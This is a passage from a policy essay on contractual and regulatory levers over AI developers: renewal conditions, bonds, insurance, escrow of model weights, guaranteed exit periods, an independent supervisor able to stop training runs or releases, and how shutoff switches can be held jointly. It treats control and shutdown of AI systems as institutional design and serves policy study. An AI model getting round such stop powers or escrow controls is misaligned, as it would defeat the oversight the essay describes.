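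The best renewal conditions are ones an inspector can check quickly, such as whether the developer kept its logs and reported incidents on time. Requiring the model to be "safe" would start a long argument just when the public most wants the service to continue.

A private licence can carry conditions too. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.AI requires a security review from any organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion that wants to offer GLM-5.3 as a service. This gives Z.AI some influence over the largest cloud companies but none over small hosting companies.

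### Bonds and insurance

A bond secures a developer's promise only if it is large enough and somebody else holds the money. US coal companies must guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they get a permit to mine. But some states let large companies rely on their own finances instead of setting money aside. When Alpha Natural Resources went bankrupt in 2015, it had guaranteed $411 million of restoration in Wyoming this way, and the state settled for a priority claim to $61 million.

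A bond suits promises with a clear test, such as letting inspectors in by a certain date. It works less well for catastrophic harm, which could cost far more than any developer can deposit.

An insurer could gain similar leverage by charging more, or refusing cover, when a developer won't accept inspections. This works only if the law or the developer's customers require insurance. Insurers may also be unwilling to provide it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. They have reason to be cautious, because a fault in one widely used model could lead thousands of customers to claim at once.

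### Escrow and time to leave

Businesses that depend on a small software company sometimes ask it to leave its source code with a third party, called an escrow agent. If the company collapses or stops supporting the product, the agent releases the code to the businesses. A ministry that uses a hosted model could ask for the same arrangement with the model's weights. It would also need the software and chips to run the model, and people who know how to run it.

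The arrangement mainly protects the customer, because the developer can no longer cut off service once the agent releases a copy of the weights. To protect the developer, the agent could hold the key to a sealed copy that the customer runs, and refuse to renew the key if the customer breaches agreed terms. In both cases the parties have to trust the agent to judge whether the conditions for acting have been met. A court or government could also order the agent to act, and thieves would have another place to steal the weights from.

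A guaranteed period to leave is simpler. In the earlier example, moving to an equally good supplier would cost a ministry $2 million, so its present supplier could charge almost $2 million extra at renewal. Suppose the supplier can also cut off the service immediately, the move takes six months, and going without the service for that time would cost the ministry $6 million. The supplier could then charge almost $8 million extra. A clause that keeps the service running for six months at the old price would bring this back to almost $2 million.

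The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, provides part of this protection. It allows a cloud customer to change provider after no more than two months' notice. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if 30 days isn't technically possible, and must keep the service running meanwhile. This probably helps many customers of hosted models recover their data, but it doesn't entitle them to take the model.

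An exit period also delays urgent suspensions. To avoid this, a contract can guarantee a six-month exit period in commercial disputes and allow immediate suspension in emergencies, but the parties then have to agree on who decides what counts as an emergency.

### An outside supervisor who can order a stop

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI can inspect and publish, but they can't stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervisor inside each leading developer with the power to stop it from starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of ability, or letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox.

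All participating developers would pay into a common fund, so no company would pay its own supervisor directly. The person with the power to order a stop would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them. A concern would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board, and finally to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

The supervisor would also need rules about evidence, appeals and how long a stop lasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend. They also propose publishing every decision to override the supervisor and reviewing its decisions not to act, because a supervisor can fail by doing nothing.

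Their main evidence comes from banking. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks agreed to let their clearing house inspect them and expel those that failed inspection. Laws later replaced this arrangement. But legal powers don't help if nobody uses them in time. Swiss supervisors worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of their powers, but they had not used the strongest ones by the time it collapsed in 2023.

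Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract first and a law later. They accept that a developer facing an expensive stop could leave the contract, reorganise itself or move the work to another country. To make leaving costly, investors, insurers, cloud companies and customers could refuse to deal with a developer that has no supervisor. A single developer also has little reason to accept stops that its competitors can ignore, so the part of the contract that requires stops would take effect only after enough competitors had signed.

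This would preserve leverage over a developer's next training run or release, whatever happened to its earlier models. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that once an open-weight model is public, there is no company where a supervisor could be stationed to oversee it.

They also set a useful standard of evidence for any switch. They call the power to stop "a claim, not a fact" unless somebody has used the switch or tested it in front of independent observers. Nobody has yet tested their own proposal in an AI company, and three of them work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

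### Why customers fear a lasting switch

A developer or government that can cut off access to an AI system can use that power to demand new terms that have nothing to do with safety. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended its access to American satellite images. The United States resumed sharing about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire. A government whose army depended on a foreign AI model might face similar pressure.

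A supplier can also hide an off switch in its product. Several Polish trains stopped working in 2022 after an independent workshop serviced them. Security researchers hired by the workshop reported finding software that disabled a train after it had spent time at the premises of the manufacturer's competitors. The manufacturer, Newag, denied responsibility and took the researchers to court. If the researchers are right, the hidden code let Newag control a repair market that its customers thought was open to competition.

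A supplier can lose sales if customers fear its product has a kill switch, even if it doesn't. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed tracking advanced chips abroad. Nvidia answered that its chips had no kill switches and should never have them, because hackers could misuse them. China's suspicion gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from local chip makers, over which the United States has no such leverage. Similarly, an AI developer that insists on a permanent kill switch may lose its most worried customers to open-weight models.

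### Who should hold the switch?

The developer knows most about how the model fails and can act quickly. But it may use a shutoff switch to raise prices, and its own government can order it to cut off foreigners, as the United States did in June 2026. The customer has no reason to stop its own copy without cause, but it also has little reason to stop its own misuse. A regulator can consider people outside the contract, but it may act for political reasons or fail to act for fear of public anger.

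Two parties can hold a switch jointly, but it matters a great deal whether both must agree to stop the model or either can stop it alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 5 per cent chance of ordering a needless stop in a given year and a 20 per cent chance of failing to act in a real emergency. If they make these mistakes independently, the results are:

| Who can stop the model | Chance of a needless stop in a year | Chance that nobody stops it in an emergency |
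|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 20% |
| Either of two | 9.75% | 4% |
| Two who must agree | 0.25% | 36% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 10% |

Requiring two of three holders to agree reduces both kinds of mistake. The three holders might be the developer, the customer and a regulator. A sealed model could follow this rule, because cryptographers have known since 1979 how to divide a secret key so that any two of three people can reconstruct it.

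The calculation fails if one government can give orders to two of the holders. A French ministry gains little from sharing control with an American company and an American regulator, because Washington could direct both. The ministry would want at least two holders outside American control, but Washington might then refuse to let the developer export the model. Britain and the United States had a similar problem with the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from the late 1950s. They solved it by giving an officer from each country a key, so that neither country could launch alone.

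Giving each party separate powers over the system may be easier than having them share one off switch. The ministry could always turn off its own copy. The developer could withhold new versions and support, but would have to give six months' notice before ending a running service. A regulator could order an immediate stop for a few days, but would need a court or an independent body to extend it. This would leave the developer some leverage at renewal and give the ministry time to find another supplier.
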